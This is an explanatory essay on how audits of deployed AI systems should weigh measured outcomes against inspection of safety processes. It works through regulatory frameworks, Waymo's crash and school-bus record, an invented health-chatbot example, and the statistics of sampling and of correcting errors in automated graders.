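# How audits of deployed AI systems should weigh measured outcomes against inspection of safety processes

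## What a deployment audit examines

An AI audit checks an AI system, and the company behind it, against claims the company has made or rules it must follow. AI auditing takes most of its vocabulary from older fields such as accounting, food safety and quality management, and people who work on AI use the terms loosely. In *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, Bogen (2025) observed that they often treat auditing, impact assessment, evaluation, assurance and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults) as interchangeable.

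A deployment audit is an independent check of an AI system in use, and of the organisation running it (the auditee), against stated claims or rules. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* uses the term differently, to mean a review of a proposal to let some group of people use a system, done before they start using it.

The European Union Agency for Railways' *Audit* page gives the usual definition of an audit, a "systematic, independent and documented process" for gathering evidence and judging how far the auditee meets the audit criteria. Under ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), the current edition of the international standard, these criteria can be laws, published standards or the organisation's own policies, separately or in combination.

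Unless someone settles the criteria in advance, two competent people can study the same data and reach opposite conclusions. This happened with COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, because its critics and its developer used different definitions of fairness. As Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) recount in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, the news organisation ProPublica reported racial disparities in how often the tool wrongly predicted reoffending, and argued that it discriminated against Black defendants. The developer replied that its scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score implied the same likelihood of reoffending whatever the defendant's race.

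### Tests, self-assessments and monitoring

Tests before release usually use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks. These tests catch some kinds of failure, but users adapt to a system and find unplanned uses for it. Vadlamani and colleagues argue that many of the most consequential behaviours appear only after release.

The system changes too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes "configuration drift", in which the underlying model stays the same but the company rewrites its standing instructions, relaxes a filter, connects a new tool or sends some users to a different model. Any of these changes can alter the risk, so auditors have to establish early on that the version they are examining is the one people are using.

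In a self-assessment, the company judges its own system. It has the best access to the facts, and Bogen notes that thorough self-assessments leave documents that outsiders can later examine. Brundage and colleagues argue that developers have trouble anticipating the outside risks of what they build, and that the people who decide whether a system is safe enough work for a company that wants to ship it. Many companies have an internal audit team with some distance from the product teams. ISO classifies that team's work as a first-party audit, rather than a second-party audit (by a customer, for example) or a third-party audit (by a certifier or for a regulator). Brundage and colleagues do not think an internal team is independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance, and the definition of a deployment audit uses "independent" in their stricter sense.

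Continuous monitoring produces a stream of mostly automatic measurements that show when something has changed. An audit uses such measurements, but it also includes checking whether the monitor works, and it ends in a signed conclusion. The boundary between the two is not settled. Vadlamani and colleagues propose making auditing itself continuous by estimating at every moment the risk that a system is violating some constraint. Brundage and colleagues would keep periodic audits for things that change slowly, such as governance, and add automated monitoring because an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

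### From the organisation to the harm

The example throughout is an invented company that runs a health-advice chatbot handling 10 million conversations a month. The company has promised that no more than one conversation in 10,000 will contain a dangerous answer, such as a wrong dose or advice to wait when the user needs an ambulance. (For simplicity, no conversation contains more than one.) It relies on three safeguards, which are technical or human measures for preventing or catching harm. An input filter stops some requests before they reach the model. An output classifier, a second, smaller model, scores each draft answer and blocks those it rates as dangerous. A human escalation team takes over conversations that the software passes to it, for instance when a user describes an overdose.

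The safety process is the organisation's set of procedures for choosing, running, testing and repairing the safeguards. A control is a single checkable step in that process, such as a required sign-off before an update goes out. The organisation's budgets, incentives and division of authority shape the safety process, and the process keeps the safeguards in order. The safeguards limit what the system does, and what the system does may hurt someone. An auditor can take measurements at every stage of this sequence.

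| Link | What an auditor can look at | In the health assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Who has authority over releases, and how they have used it | Whether the head of safety has ever delayed an update |
| Safety process | Whether each control operated throughout the period | Share of filter updates with a signed test result |
| Safeguard | How much it catches of what it should catch | Share of dangerous drafts that the output classifier blocks |
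| System behaviour | What the system does in real use | Dangerous answers per 10,000 conversations |
| Harm | What happened to people | Users who took a wrong dose on the assistant's advice |

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, uses a longer chain that runs from institutions and laws through training design, training data and the system's capabilities to its effects on the world. The five links above leave out most of what happens during training because a deployment audit starts from a system already in use. This omission is a problem if our company rents its model from a larger developer, because part of the chain is then inside another firm. Brundage and colleagues hold that an audit of the downstream company is fully credible only if somebody has also audited the model it builds on.

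Harm is the most important link and the hardest to observe. A user who takes the wrong dose may recover without telling anyone, or go to a hospital where nobody asks about a chatbot. Even when officials investigate a death, the cause can remain in doubt. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) cites a London coroner's finding that social media contributed to a 14-year-old girl's suicide. The finding came years after her death, and the paper adds that a precise causal link is difficult to establish in any individual case. Auditors therefore tend to measure the previous link, the system's behaviour. The health company's promise also concerns behaviour, since it limits dangerous answers rather than injuries.

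Real companies also run several chains at once. The health company might offer a public app and sell clinics a second version with a looser filter. An auditor who studied only the app could write an accurate report and still miss the larger risk. Brundage and colleagues call this error portfolio blindness.

### Outcome evidence and process evidence

Outcome evidence comes from the last two links. It consists of records of what the system did and what followed. Three examples:

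- the rate of dangerous answers in a random sample of a chatbot's conversations
- the number of confirmed cases in which a coding agent permanently deleted a user's files
- the gap between racial groups in how often a tool like COMPAS wrongly predicts reoffending

Numbers of this kind are outcome metrics, meaning measured results of the system's use.

Process evidence comes from the organisation and its safety process, and concerns what people do to prevent harm. Again three examples:

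- release checklists showing that staff ran the required safety tests before each update
- an escalation log showing how long flagged conversations waited for a human
- interviews that reveal whether staff take release decisions the way the written policy lays down

Brundage and colleagues say auditors should see material of all three kinds. Their AI Assurance Levels grade how much confidence an audit can support, with higher levels tied to deeper access.

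Whether evidence concerns outcomes or processes is a separate question from whether the auditor produced it or the company supplied it. Buck, who writes on the forum LessWrong and works at Redwood, an AI safety group, distinguishes generating new facts from analysing existing evidence, and complains that work on AI auditing, including *Frontier AI Auditing*, keeps conflating the two. Tests for dangerous capabilities generate new facts, while the evaluation group METR was analysing existing evidence when it reviewed the AI developer Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models.

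An auditor can measure outcomes directly or use the company's own figures. For the health assistant, the auditor could have doctors read a fresh sample of conversations, or could take the company's monthly count of dangerous answers and check how staff arrived at it. The company's count is only as reliable as the counting procedure, so an auditor who uses it also needs process evidence.

The safeguard link in the middle of the chain is measured by its block rate, the share of dangerous cases that the safeguard stops. This is neither an outcome measure nor a process measure. It measures performance, whereas a checklist records only that somebody did something, but it covers one part of the system and does not by itself determine how safe people are. Coglianese, in slides on the design of safety rules, describes requirements of this type as applying at points on a causal pathway to the ultimate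 problem. One example in the slides is a requirement that a building's occupants be able to get out within a set time, and a building can meet it without ever having had a fire.

A little arithmetic shows the gap between a block rate and an outcome. Suppose that 20,000 of the health assistant's monthly conversations would end in a dangerous answer if it had no safeguards, and that the three safeguards together stop 95% of them. The number that gets through is

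20,000 × (1 − 0.95) = 1,000.

If a new diet drug becomes popular and the number of risky conversations doubles to 40,000, the same safeguards let 2,000 through. Users receive twice as many dangerous answers even though the block rate has not changed.

The auditor must also ask where the 95% came from. To calculate it from live traffic, someone has to read conversations that no safeguard flagged and find the dangerous answers the safeguards missed. The alternative is a challenge test, in which the auditor tries to make the safeguard fail. That gives a block rate against the auditor's chosen attacks, which may be harder or easier to block than what real users type.

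### Three kinds of rule

An auditor has to establish different things under different kinds of rules. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by whether they intervene at the planning, acting or output stage of an organisation's work. Writers on AI governance have adopted much the same division. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), for example, distinguishes prescriptive, performance-based and management-based regulation.

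Some rules prescribe a method, and the auditor checks whether the company followed it. Coglianese and Crum suggest that a law might require chatbots to respond to requests for self-harm instructions with crisis hotline details. They put the European Union AI Act's standards for the statistical properties of training data in the same category.

Other rules require a result and leave the method open. A car's braking system has to pass a standard braking test whether or not it contains any AI. The health company's limit of one in 10,000 is this kind of rule, so the auditor checks whether the company meets it.

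The third kind requires a company to manage its own risk. The AI Act requires a "continuous iterative process" of risk management for high-risk systems but doesn't specify what safeguards the process should produce. Food safety regulators have used such rules for longer. Since 1996 the US Department of Agriculture has required meat and poultry processors to identify the hazards at each stage of production, pick the points where they can control them, set their own limit for each point, monitor it, correct deviations and keep records. An auditor can easily confirm that such a plan exists, but judging whether it is any good is much harder. Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that what counts as good management is ambiguous.

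The common names for these rules are unreliable, and some professionals say "performance-based" when they mean rules about management. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* instead sorts rules by whether they command means or ends, and by whether they address one contributor to a problem or the whole problem. This yields a fourth type, the general duty, such as an employer's duty to keep the workplace free from recognised hazards. A general duty contains no number or procedure for an auditor to check, and it works mostly through penalties and lawsuits after something has gone wrong.

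Coglianese and Crum think that AI regulation should rely mainly on rules about management. They argue that AI has too many uses, and that the outputs that matter are often too numerous or too hard to define for an outside regulator to set limits on them. They make an exception for narrow, well-defined tasks such as braking. The health assistant falls between these cases. It has a single purpose, but people can type anything into it, and doctors will disagree about some of the answers. A limit on dangerous answers is workable there if someone first defines "dangerous" in writing.

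The three kinds of rule do not each require a different kind of evidence. An auditor can check a hotline rule by sending the chatbot test messages and reading its replies. To check a limit on results, the auditor must first find out how the company counts them. Current laws mix the three kinds of rule, so one audit may have to cover all three.

The health company's own limit of one dangerous answer per 10,000 conversations allows 1,000 dangerous answers in a month of ten million conversations, or 12,000 a year. It counts a poor tip about a cold remedy the same as a lethal dose. Suppose the company shows its auditor a year of monthly figures, all below 1,000. A thorough inspection of the safeguards and the people who run them would take months, and Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that an audit of that depth costs $1 million or more. The company would rather not pay for it.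 Should the auditor accept the year of good results instead?

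## When an auditor can rely on measured outcomes

Some people who design AI regulation support the company's preference. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that governments decide what results AI companies must achieve and license private regulators to work out how. Gillian Hadfield studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, which such a regime would presumably cover.

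### The case for outcomes

Hadfield and Clark argue that legislatures write rules slowly and know less about the technology than the companies do. A law that prescribes a particular filter or training method may therefore be out of date before it takes effect. A limit on accidents stays useful longer because it still applies when the company changes its methods.

They also argue on democratic grounds that engineers on a standards committee have no mandate to decide how much risk to accept in return for how much benefit, because that is a choice about values. Their example is an ISO technical report on bias in AI systems, which offers statistical measures for something that courts and regulators elsewhere decide by weighing evidence and case law. If a government sets the required outcome, elected officials answer for the value judgement and specialists handle the technical work.

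The outcome could be a number, such as how often a bank's software approves fraudulent transactions, or a principle, such as a reasonably low incidence of accidents. Each AI company would have to buy the services of a licensed private regulator, and the government would judge that regulator by results. For self-driving cars it could track accidents and congestion. For banks it could pull random samples of transactions and look for money laundering. A regulator whose clients did badly could lose its licence. (The private regulators would be competing for the custom of the companies they police, an obvious conflict of interest.)

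Fathom, an American nonprofit, promotes a similar scheme in which a government designates private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to assess AI systems. *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, by Hadfield and Fathom's chief executive, Freedman, compares the outcomes a government might set for AI with existing limits on emissions. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* says that conventional regulation tends to focus on whether companies followed procedures. A company can complete every required form and still hurt people. The document summarises a workshop at which one speaker said that impact "should be the only layer we care about" in evaluations.

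The same document acknowledges that current evaluations are incomplete. Evaluators typically try a handful of prompts, but some real failures emerge only after hundreds of turns of conversation. Evaluators also tend to test for harms they already know how to measure. This is a problem for a scheme built on outcomes, because an auditor can't verify a result that nobody knows how to measure, even if the law requires it.

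### Choosing between results and management

In Coglianese and Lazer's framework, the best kind of rule depends largely on how much it costs to measure results accurately. It also depends on how similar the regulated companies are to one another and how much they change over time. Coglianese and Lazer assume that a company usually knows better than the government how to reduce the harm it causes, but has too little reason to spend money on doing so or to reveal what it knows.

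| | Companies alike and stable | Companies varied or changing |
|---|---|---|
| Results cheap to measure | Require a method or a result | Require a result |
| Results costly to measure | Require a method | Require companies to manage their own risks |

A regulator can sometimes measure a close proxy instead of the result. Carbon dioxide emissions, for instance, depend closely on what a plant burns, so measuring the fuel is enough. Where results are costly to measure and companies differ, Coglianese and Lazer see a strong case for requiring companies to manage their risks. They warn that this works only if companies build the public goal into their plans and then carry the plans out.

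Coglianese and Crum favour rules about management because AI has so many uses, which in effect puts most AI in the bottom right of that table. They add that companies often reconfigure AI products and that some harms are hidden, so a duty to search for those harms may be the only practical rule. One of their examples is a 2018 crash in Arizona, where a self-driving car killed a woman crossing the road at night. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never settled on a classification. A count of accidents could include her death only after it happened, but Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside review of the company's plans might have prompted more night-time testing before the crash.

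Both camps distrust prescribed methods. Coglianese and Crum point out, for example, that a ban on racial variables won't stop a model from inferring race from postcodes. The camps disagree about whether outsiders can measure the results that matter at a tolerable cost. Hadfield and Clark expect private regulators to bring the cost down by investing in new tools, such as software that scans driving data for risky behaviour. If they are right, some uses of AI will move up a row in the table, though nobody has shown that all of them will.

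An auditor can examine one system and decide for each harm whether to rely on measured outcomes, which is easier than picking a rule for a whole industry, as a legislature has to do.

### Seven conditions for relying on results

An auditor can rely mainly on measured outcomes when the harm is frequent enough to count, visible, quick to appear, attributable to the system and reversible. Someone other than the auditee must also do the measuring, and the system and its users must stay much the same.

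First, the harm must occur often enough for the auditor to estimate its rate. If it occurs several hundred times a month, the auditor can estimate how common it is and notice within weeks if it gets worse. If it occurs once in several years, a dangerous system could easily go months without an incident, just as a safe one would. The sample an auditor needs grows quickly as the harm gets rarer.

Someone must also be able to see the harm. Coglianese and Lazer describe how American meat inspectors traditionally examined carcasses by sight and smell, a routine known as "poke and sniff". Inspectors can't see or smell most bacteria, so contaminated meat could pass, and concern about this helped push regulators towards requiring hazard plans. AI systems cause invisible harms too. A job applicant may never learn that software ranked her low, and a programmer may not notice a security hole in code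 that an AI assistant wrote.

Measured outcomes are also less useful when harm takes years to appear. A wrong dose can hurt someone within hours, but advice to stop taking a blood-pressure drug might lead to a stroke five years later. By then the company will have replaced the model several times, so even accurate results will describe a system that is no longer in use.

It is hard to tell how much harm an AI system caused when the same harm has other causes. People consult a health chatbot because they already feel unwell, and some of them will end up in hospital whatever it tells them. An auditor who counts hospital admissions needs a comparison group, such as similar patients who didn't use the chatbot. Otherwise the auditor could blame the chatbot for admissions caused by a bad flu season, or judge it safe because a mild winter kept admissions low.

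An auditor may be able to measure a harm accurately even if it is irreversible, but only after people have suffered it. When a shopping assistant overcharges customers, the company can refund them and fix the fault, so waiting for the data does little lasting harm. When the harm is a fatal dose, patients have already died by the time it appears in the data.

A company that measures its own outcomes chooses what counts as harm, which cases to exclude and which denominator to use. It can make each choice honestly and still favour itself. It can also cheat, as Volkswagen did when it programmed diesel cars to run cleaner during emissions tests. Auditors are often only partly independent. For example, an auditor who draws a fresh sample of conversations still relies on the company to hand over complete logs.

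The last condition is stability. Past results are a guide to next month's only if the system and its users stay similar. Companies constantly change their systems, through the configuration drift that Brundage and colleagues describe, and users change too. For example, teenagers may take up an app built for adults. Attackers are the extreme case because they look for whatever nobody has tried yet.

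Auditors can fix some of these failures. They can pay for an independent count, and doctors who read transcripts can spot dangerous advice that the patient missed. Measuring what the system said, instead of what later happened to the user, removes most of the delay and much of the doubt about causes. But auditors can't change how rare or irreversible a harm is, however much they spend. Where a harm is both rare and irreversible, a clean record should count for little, even if all the other conditions hold.

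### The rule in financial auditing

Financial auditors have faced a similar choice for decades. They can check the figures directly, for instance by asking a company's customers to confirm what they owe, or they can test the controls meant to keep the figures right, such as a second signature on large payments. International Standard on Auditing 330 (ISA 330), which covers how auditors respond to the risks they identify, limits their freedom to use only one of these methods.

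ISA 330 requires auditors to test controls if they plan to rely on them or if direct checks alone cannot give them enough evidence. The second situation can arise when a business runs entirely on computers and keeps no record of its transactions outside its own system. An auditor who sampled the transactions could only check them against records from that same system.

The standard also requires auditors to do some direct checks on every material class of transactions, balance and disclosure, however good the controls look. An item is material if it is big enough to affect the decisions of someone reading the accounts. Two reasons for the requirement are that the auditor's judgement of the risk could be wrong and that managers can override controls.

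In a deployment audit, the equivalent of the first requirement is to inspect the safety process wherever the seven conditions fail. The equivalent of the second is to examine what the system does, however impressive its safety process is. The comparison with financial audits is imperfect because accounts mostly describe a past year, whereas readers of an AI audit want to know whether the system will be safe next month. An equally good sample is therefore weaker evidence in an AI audit than in a financial one.

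### Waymo's crash record

Driverless taxis come close to meeting the conditions for ordinary injury crashes. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, publishes its crash record and the underlying data. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. They were in roughly 180 injury crashes, 82% fewer than the 1,020 or so expected of human drivers over the same distance. Three of their crashes seriously injured or killed someone, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 expected of human drivers.

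Waymo built the human benchmark from police reports and mileage estimates for the areas where it operates. It left out freeways and gave extra weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also adjusted the human injury figures for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that never reach the police. It did not make this adjustment for serious injuries, so if anything the 95% is probably too low. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, but only those in which something touched its car. If a Waymo stopped abruptly and two other cars collided while avoiding it, Waymo would not count that crash.

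Waymo has driven far enough to settle how its cars compare with human drivers on injuries, but not on deaths, for which it publishes no separate comparison. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) objects that Waymo's mileage is tiny beside the three trillion miles that Americans drive each year, but the precision of the comparison depends mainly on the size of the smaller sample and the size of the difference.

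Infobae also reports a better objection, that part of Waymo's advantage may come from automatic emergency braking, which many ordinary new cars have, because the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers. But when the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared insurance claims for Waymo's cars with those for human-driven models from 2018 to 2021, Waymo's cars still had 90% fewer claims for bodily injury.

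Waymo can't measure itself independently, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, did its own analysis of crashes from 2021 to 2024. Companies had been reporting even trivial scrapes, so the researchers removed duplicates and then judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes they assessed, across all companies, met that standard. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The injury figure is almost the same as Waymo's own, despite the different method and period. Police-reportable crashes were 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

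Even this check depended on Waymo's cooperation. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles driven. Waymo discloses its mileage voluntarily, but its competitors do not, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. The president of IIHS said the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring" of a large expansion.

### The school buses

The crash figures did not indicate how Waymo's cars behaved around school buses. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus flashing its red lights while children get on or off. In October 2025 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Georgia failed to stop properly. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company announced a voluntary recall in December. Waymo said its recent software fixes were sufficient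 and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

By then, officials in Austin had counted at least 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. According to the trade publication School Bus Fleet, the school district complained that five of the violations happened after Waymo had assured it in writing that software updates had fixed the problem.

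The violations continued after the recall. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin passed a bus with its stop arms out after a remote worker in Michigan wrongly answered "No" to a prompt. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating and notes that six vehicles in total passed the stopped bus and that no crash occurred. Koopman wrote in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall had not fully fixed the problem. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it had, covering 2,895 vehicles, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo declared the fix complete. Waymo replied that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026, according to the Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

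A car that passes a bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to a crash count. If one such car had seriously injured a child, Waymo's serious crashes would have risen from three to four, and its advantage over human drivers would have fallen only from about 95% to about 93%. Infobae reports that Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, has complained more generally that aggregate dashboards can serve as public relations and play down unusual cases.

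The injury record still counts despite the violations. Human drivers pass stopped school buses too, and a tally of violations alone can't show whether Waymo's cars do it more often. But Waymo's cars share their software, so one fault can cause the same mistake across the whole fleet. An auditor could test for such a fault by driving the cars past a bus with its lights flashing, and could ask how Waymo had tested its fix before telling the school district that the problem was over.

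Waymo bases its claim to be safe enough on a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, which it completes before releasing a configuration of its system. It treats crash data as a later check on that process. The data also have gaps that only knowledge of the company's operations would fill. The published comparison pools many software releases and covers only surface streets. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service to improve how its cars handle construction zones. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026), on the Arizona news site tucson.com, found no recorded incidents in Phoenix connected with freeway construction, so an auditor who looked only at incidents there would have seen no reason for the pause.

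### Severe misuse of a general-purpose model

Nearly all of these conditions fail for the risk that someone uses a general-purpose model to make a biological weapon. The expected number of attacks in a year is close to zero whether the safeguards are good or bad. People planning an attack would hide it, perhaps by spreading innocent-looking questions over several accounts. Months or years could pass between the conversation and the attack, and investigators might never establish how much the model had contributed and how much came from textbooks or a rival's product. The deaths would be irreversible, and the company itself would hold the best records of what happened.

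The worst of these failures may be that models' capabilities are not stable over time. A company may have gone years without an attack because its earlier models were too weak to help an attacker much. In that case, its record is almost no evidence of how well the safeguards on a more capable successor work.

Hadfield and Clark use this risk as an example. They propose that a government appoint experts to license companies that test models. The experts would ask whether a company's tests justify high confidence that a model won't help terrorists make biological toxins, and would decide for themselves what "high confidence" means. Hadfield and Clark call this a focus on outcomes, but the experts wouldn't be counting attacks. In a deployment audit, their work would be classed as expert judgement about challenge tests, which concern safeguards. This classification doesn't undermine the proposal,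 since a government could still leave the methods open. But two of the best-known advocates of outcome standards are then relying on another kind of evidence when the harm is rare and catastrophic.

A numerical pass mark does not make a test an outcome metric. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard for generative AI under which developers must keep a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it is asked. An auditor can check that easily, but a model that answered 25 of 500 such questions would pass, and an attacker might need only one of those answers.

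An auditor can still use outcome evidence for other harms from the same model. If the model also works as a coding agent, the auditor can count how often it deletes users' files. These deletions happen often enough to measure, users notice them quickly, and backups make much of the damage reversible.

### The health company's year of figures

The health assistant can cause both sorts of harm. Suppose the company's monthly counts average 800 dangerous answers in 10 million conversations, or 0.8 per 10,000, against a promised limit of 1 per 10,000. Because the promise concerns answers, a doctor can judge a transcript immediately, without tracing the patient, and the answer clearly came from the chatbot. The evidence is weaker on independence, because the company did the counting, and on stability, because in this example the company replaced its output classifier at the start of November.

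Ten of the twelve months of data now come from a system that no longer exists. The other two months still contain about 1,600 dangerous answers, which is enough to show whether the new classifier is doing better or worse overall. Potentially fatal answers are much rarer. If the old system produced one every two months, November and December should contain about one if the risk is unchanged and about two if the new classifier has doubled it. An auditor who finds one or two such answers can't tell whether the risk has doubled.

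The total can also hide a group of users, much as Waymo's crash rate hid the buses. Imagine that 100,000 of the monthly conversations are about medicine for children, and that 200 of the 800 dangerous answers occur in them:

200 ÷ 100,000 = 20 per 10,000

600 ÷ 9,900,000 ≈ 0.6 per 10,000

Parents asking about their children's medicine face 20 times the promised limit, yet the company is still keeping its promise as worded. The auditor will discover this only by thinking to separate the figures for questions about children. The complaints log and the escalation team can help the auditor identify such groups.

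The auditor can use outcomes to decide whether the company has kept its promise since November, once independent doctors have read enough conversations to confirm the count. For potentially fatal answers, the auditor needs challenge tests of the new classifier, records of how staff tested it before the switch, and evidence that the escalation team reaches overdose cases in time. The company is spared some of the inspection it hoped to avoid, but it still has to pay for these checks.

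## Measuring the rate of harm from a sample

The health company's figure of 800 dangerous answers a month is its own count. Independent doctors can check it by reading a random sample of the ten million conversations. From the sample, the auditor calculates an upper confidence bound, which is the highest harm rate that is plausible given the sample at a stated confidence level, and compares that bound with the promised limit of one in 10,000.

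The work goes in this order:

1. Define the harm in writing, and decide whether to count answers, conversations or users.
2. List every record that could end up in the sample.
3. Fix the sample size and the pass mark, then draw records at random.
4. Grade each record against the definition.
5. Calculate the upper confidence bound.
6. Report the bound along with whatever the list left out.

Even specialists disagree about which AI responses are unsafe. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians who rated the chatbot's replies to distressed users agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. Vadlamani and colleagues observe that much work on AI safety assumes people will know unsafe behaviour when they see it, but counting it requires a more reliable method. The health assistant's auditor could have two doctors grade every suspect conversation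 separately and ask a third to settle their disagreements. The doctors also need to see the whole conversation. If a user mentions blood thinners at the start and asks about painkillers twenty messages later, the final answer will look harmless by itself.

The list a sample is drawn from matters as much as how it is drawn. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations to estimate how often OpenAI's models misbehave. They sampled uniformly, but from a list that excluded Temporary Chats, traffic from other companies' software, and conversations with business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI staff, and users who don't let OpenAI improve its models with their data. For technical reasons, they also dropped every conversation with a file attached. They say their estimates best represent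 these filtered conversations. If the health company dropped attachments too, its auditor would never see what the assistant tells people who upload a photo of a pill packet.

The auditor should make the draw, since a company that picks the records can manipulate the sample. (Auditors also sample the records of controls, such as release sign-offs, when they inspect a safety process.)

### The zero-failure rule

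The simplest plan is to read *n* conversations and pass the system only if none contains a dangerous answer. Suppose that a fraction *p* of all conversations do contain one. A randomly drawn conversation is then clean with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* of them are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor wants a sample so large that a system right at the limit would come out clean only 5% of the time:

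(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a limit of one in 10,000, *n* is 29,956, or about 30,000 conversations. At two minutes each, that is 1,000 hours of reading.

For small *p*, *n* is about 3/*p*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3 and that of 1 − *p* is very close to −*p*. Conversely, if an auditor finds no harm in *n* conversations, the upper confidence bound on the rate is about 3/*n*. An auditor who has read 3,000 conversations and found no harm can say only that the rate is probably below one in 1,000, which is ten times the company's limit.

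The 95% means that if the true rate were at or above the limit, a sample of this size would come out clean at most one time in 20. It isn't the probability that a system with a clean sample is safe, which also depends on how likely the system was to be safe before anyone read the sample.

The auditor needs about 46,000 clean conversations for 99% confidence and about 6,900 for 50%. At 50%, a chatbot exactly at its limit would pass the test half the time. The car industry sometimes accepts 50% for vehicle components, according to *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock that applies the same formula to self-driving cars.

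### What a strict plan costs

The zero-failure plan needs the fewest conversations, but good systems often fail it. Suppose the assistant gives one dangerous answer per 100,000 conversations, a tenth of the allowed rate. A sample of 30,000 conversations then contains 0.3 dangerous answers on average and has a 26% chance of containing at least one, which would fail the audit.

The auditor can allow one or two failures if the sample is larger. The table gives the sample size at which a system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit passes only 5% of the time.

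| Dangerous answers allowed | Conversations to read | Chance of failing a system at 0.1 per 10,000 | Chance of failing a system at 0.8 per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 26% | 91% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 8% | 89% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 3% | 88% |

The auditor has to choose a row before grading starts. Suppose the auditor reads 30,000 conversations, finds one dangerous answer, and only then decides to continue to 47,400 under the one-failure plan. A system at the limit then has two chances to pass, and its overall chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

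If the health company's own count is right, its assistant gives 0.8 dangerous answers per 10,000 conversations, which is within the promised limit of 1. Yet the last column shows that it would fail any of these plans about nine times in ten, because the samples are too small to distinguish 0.8 from 1. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, an auditor has to observe (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 failures to estimate a rate to within 20% at 95% confidence, however common or rare the failure is. At 0.8 per 10,000, finding 96 dangerous answers takes 1.2 million conversations. For an 80% chance of passing, the company would need a sample of about 1.4 million conversations, which would occupy about 25 doctors for a year.

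An auditor can show that a company complies from a small sample if its true rate of harm is far below the limit, but needs a very large sample if the rate is only just below it. The auditor can reduce the human work by having software do most of the reading.

### Graders that make mistakes

Many companies use a second AI model, often called an LLM judge, to grade conversations. Sensitivity and specificity measure its errors. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous conversations it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless ones it does not flag.

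Suppose the health company's grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%, and the assistant is exactly at its limit of 1,000 dangerous conversations a month. The grader flags 900 of them and misses 100. It also flags 0.1% of the 9,999,000 harmless conversations, or 9,999. Only 8% of the roughly 10,900 flagged conversations are therefore dangerous, and counting every flag as a dangerous answer would give nearly eleven times the true rate. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

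Epidemiologists correct for this with the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for AI graders. Flags come from two sources, dangerous conversations that the grader catches and harmless ones that it gets wrong:

flagged share = sensitivity × harm rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − harm rate)

Solving for the harm rate gives

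harm rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the flagged share is 0.00109. The numerator is 0.00009 and the denominator is 0.899, so the corrected rate is 0.0001, which matches the true rate of one in 10,000.

This works because the example assumes that the auditor knows the grader's error rates exactly. Suppose the auditor believes that specificity is 99.9% but it is really 99.89%. The grader would flag about 11,900 conversations, and the formula would estimate 2,100 dangerous answers, about double the true number. If specificity is really 99.91%, the formula gives a harm rate slightly below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written peer reviews, sets such results to zero, which would be dangerous in a safety audit.

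To estimate the grader's specificity to within a hundredth of a percentage point, doctors would have to confirm that about 380,000 conversations are harmless and count how many of them the grader flags. The peer-review study estimated its grader's specificity from 94 examples and included the uncertainty in that estimate in its confidence intervals. If an auditor of the health assistant did the same, the resulting interval would be too wide to use.

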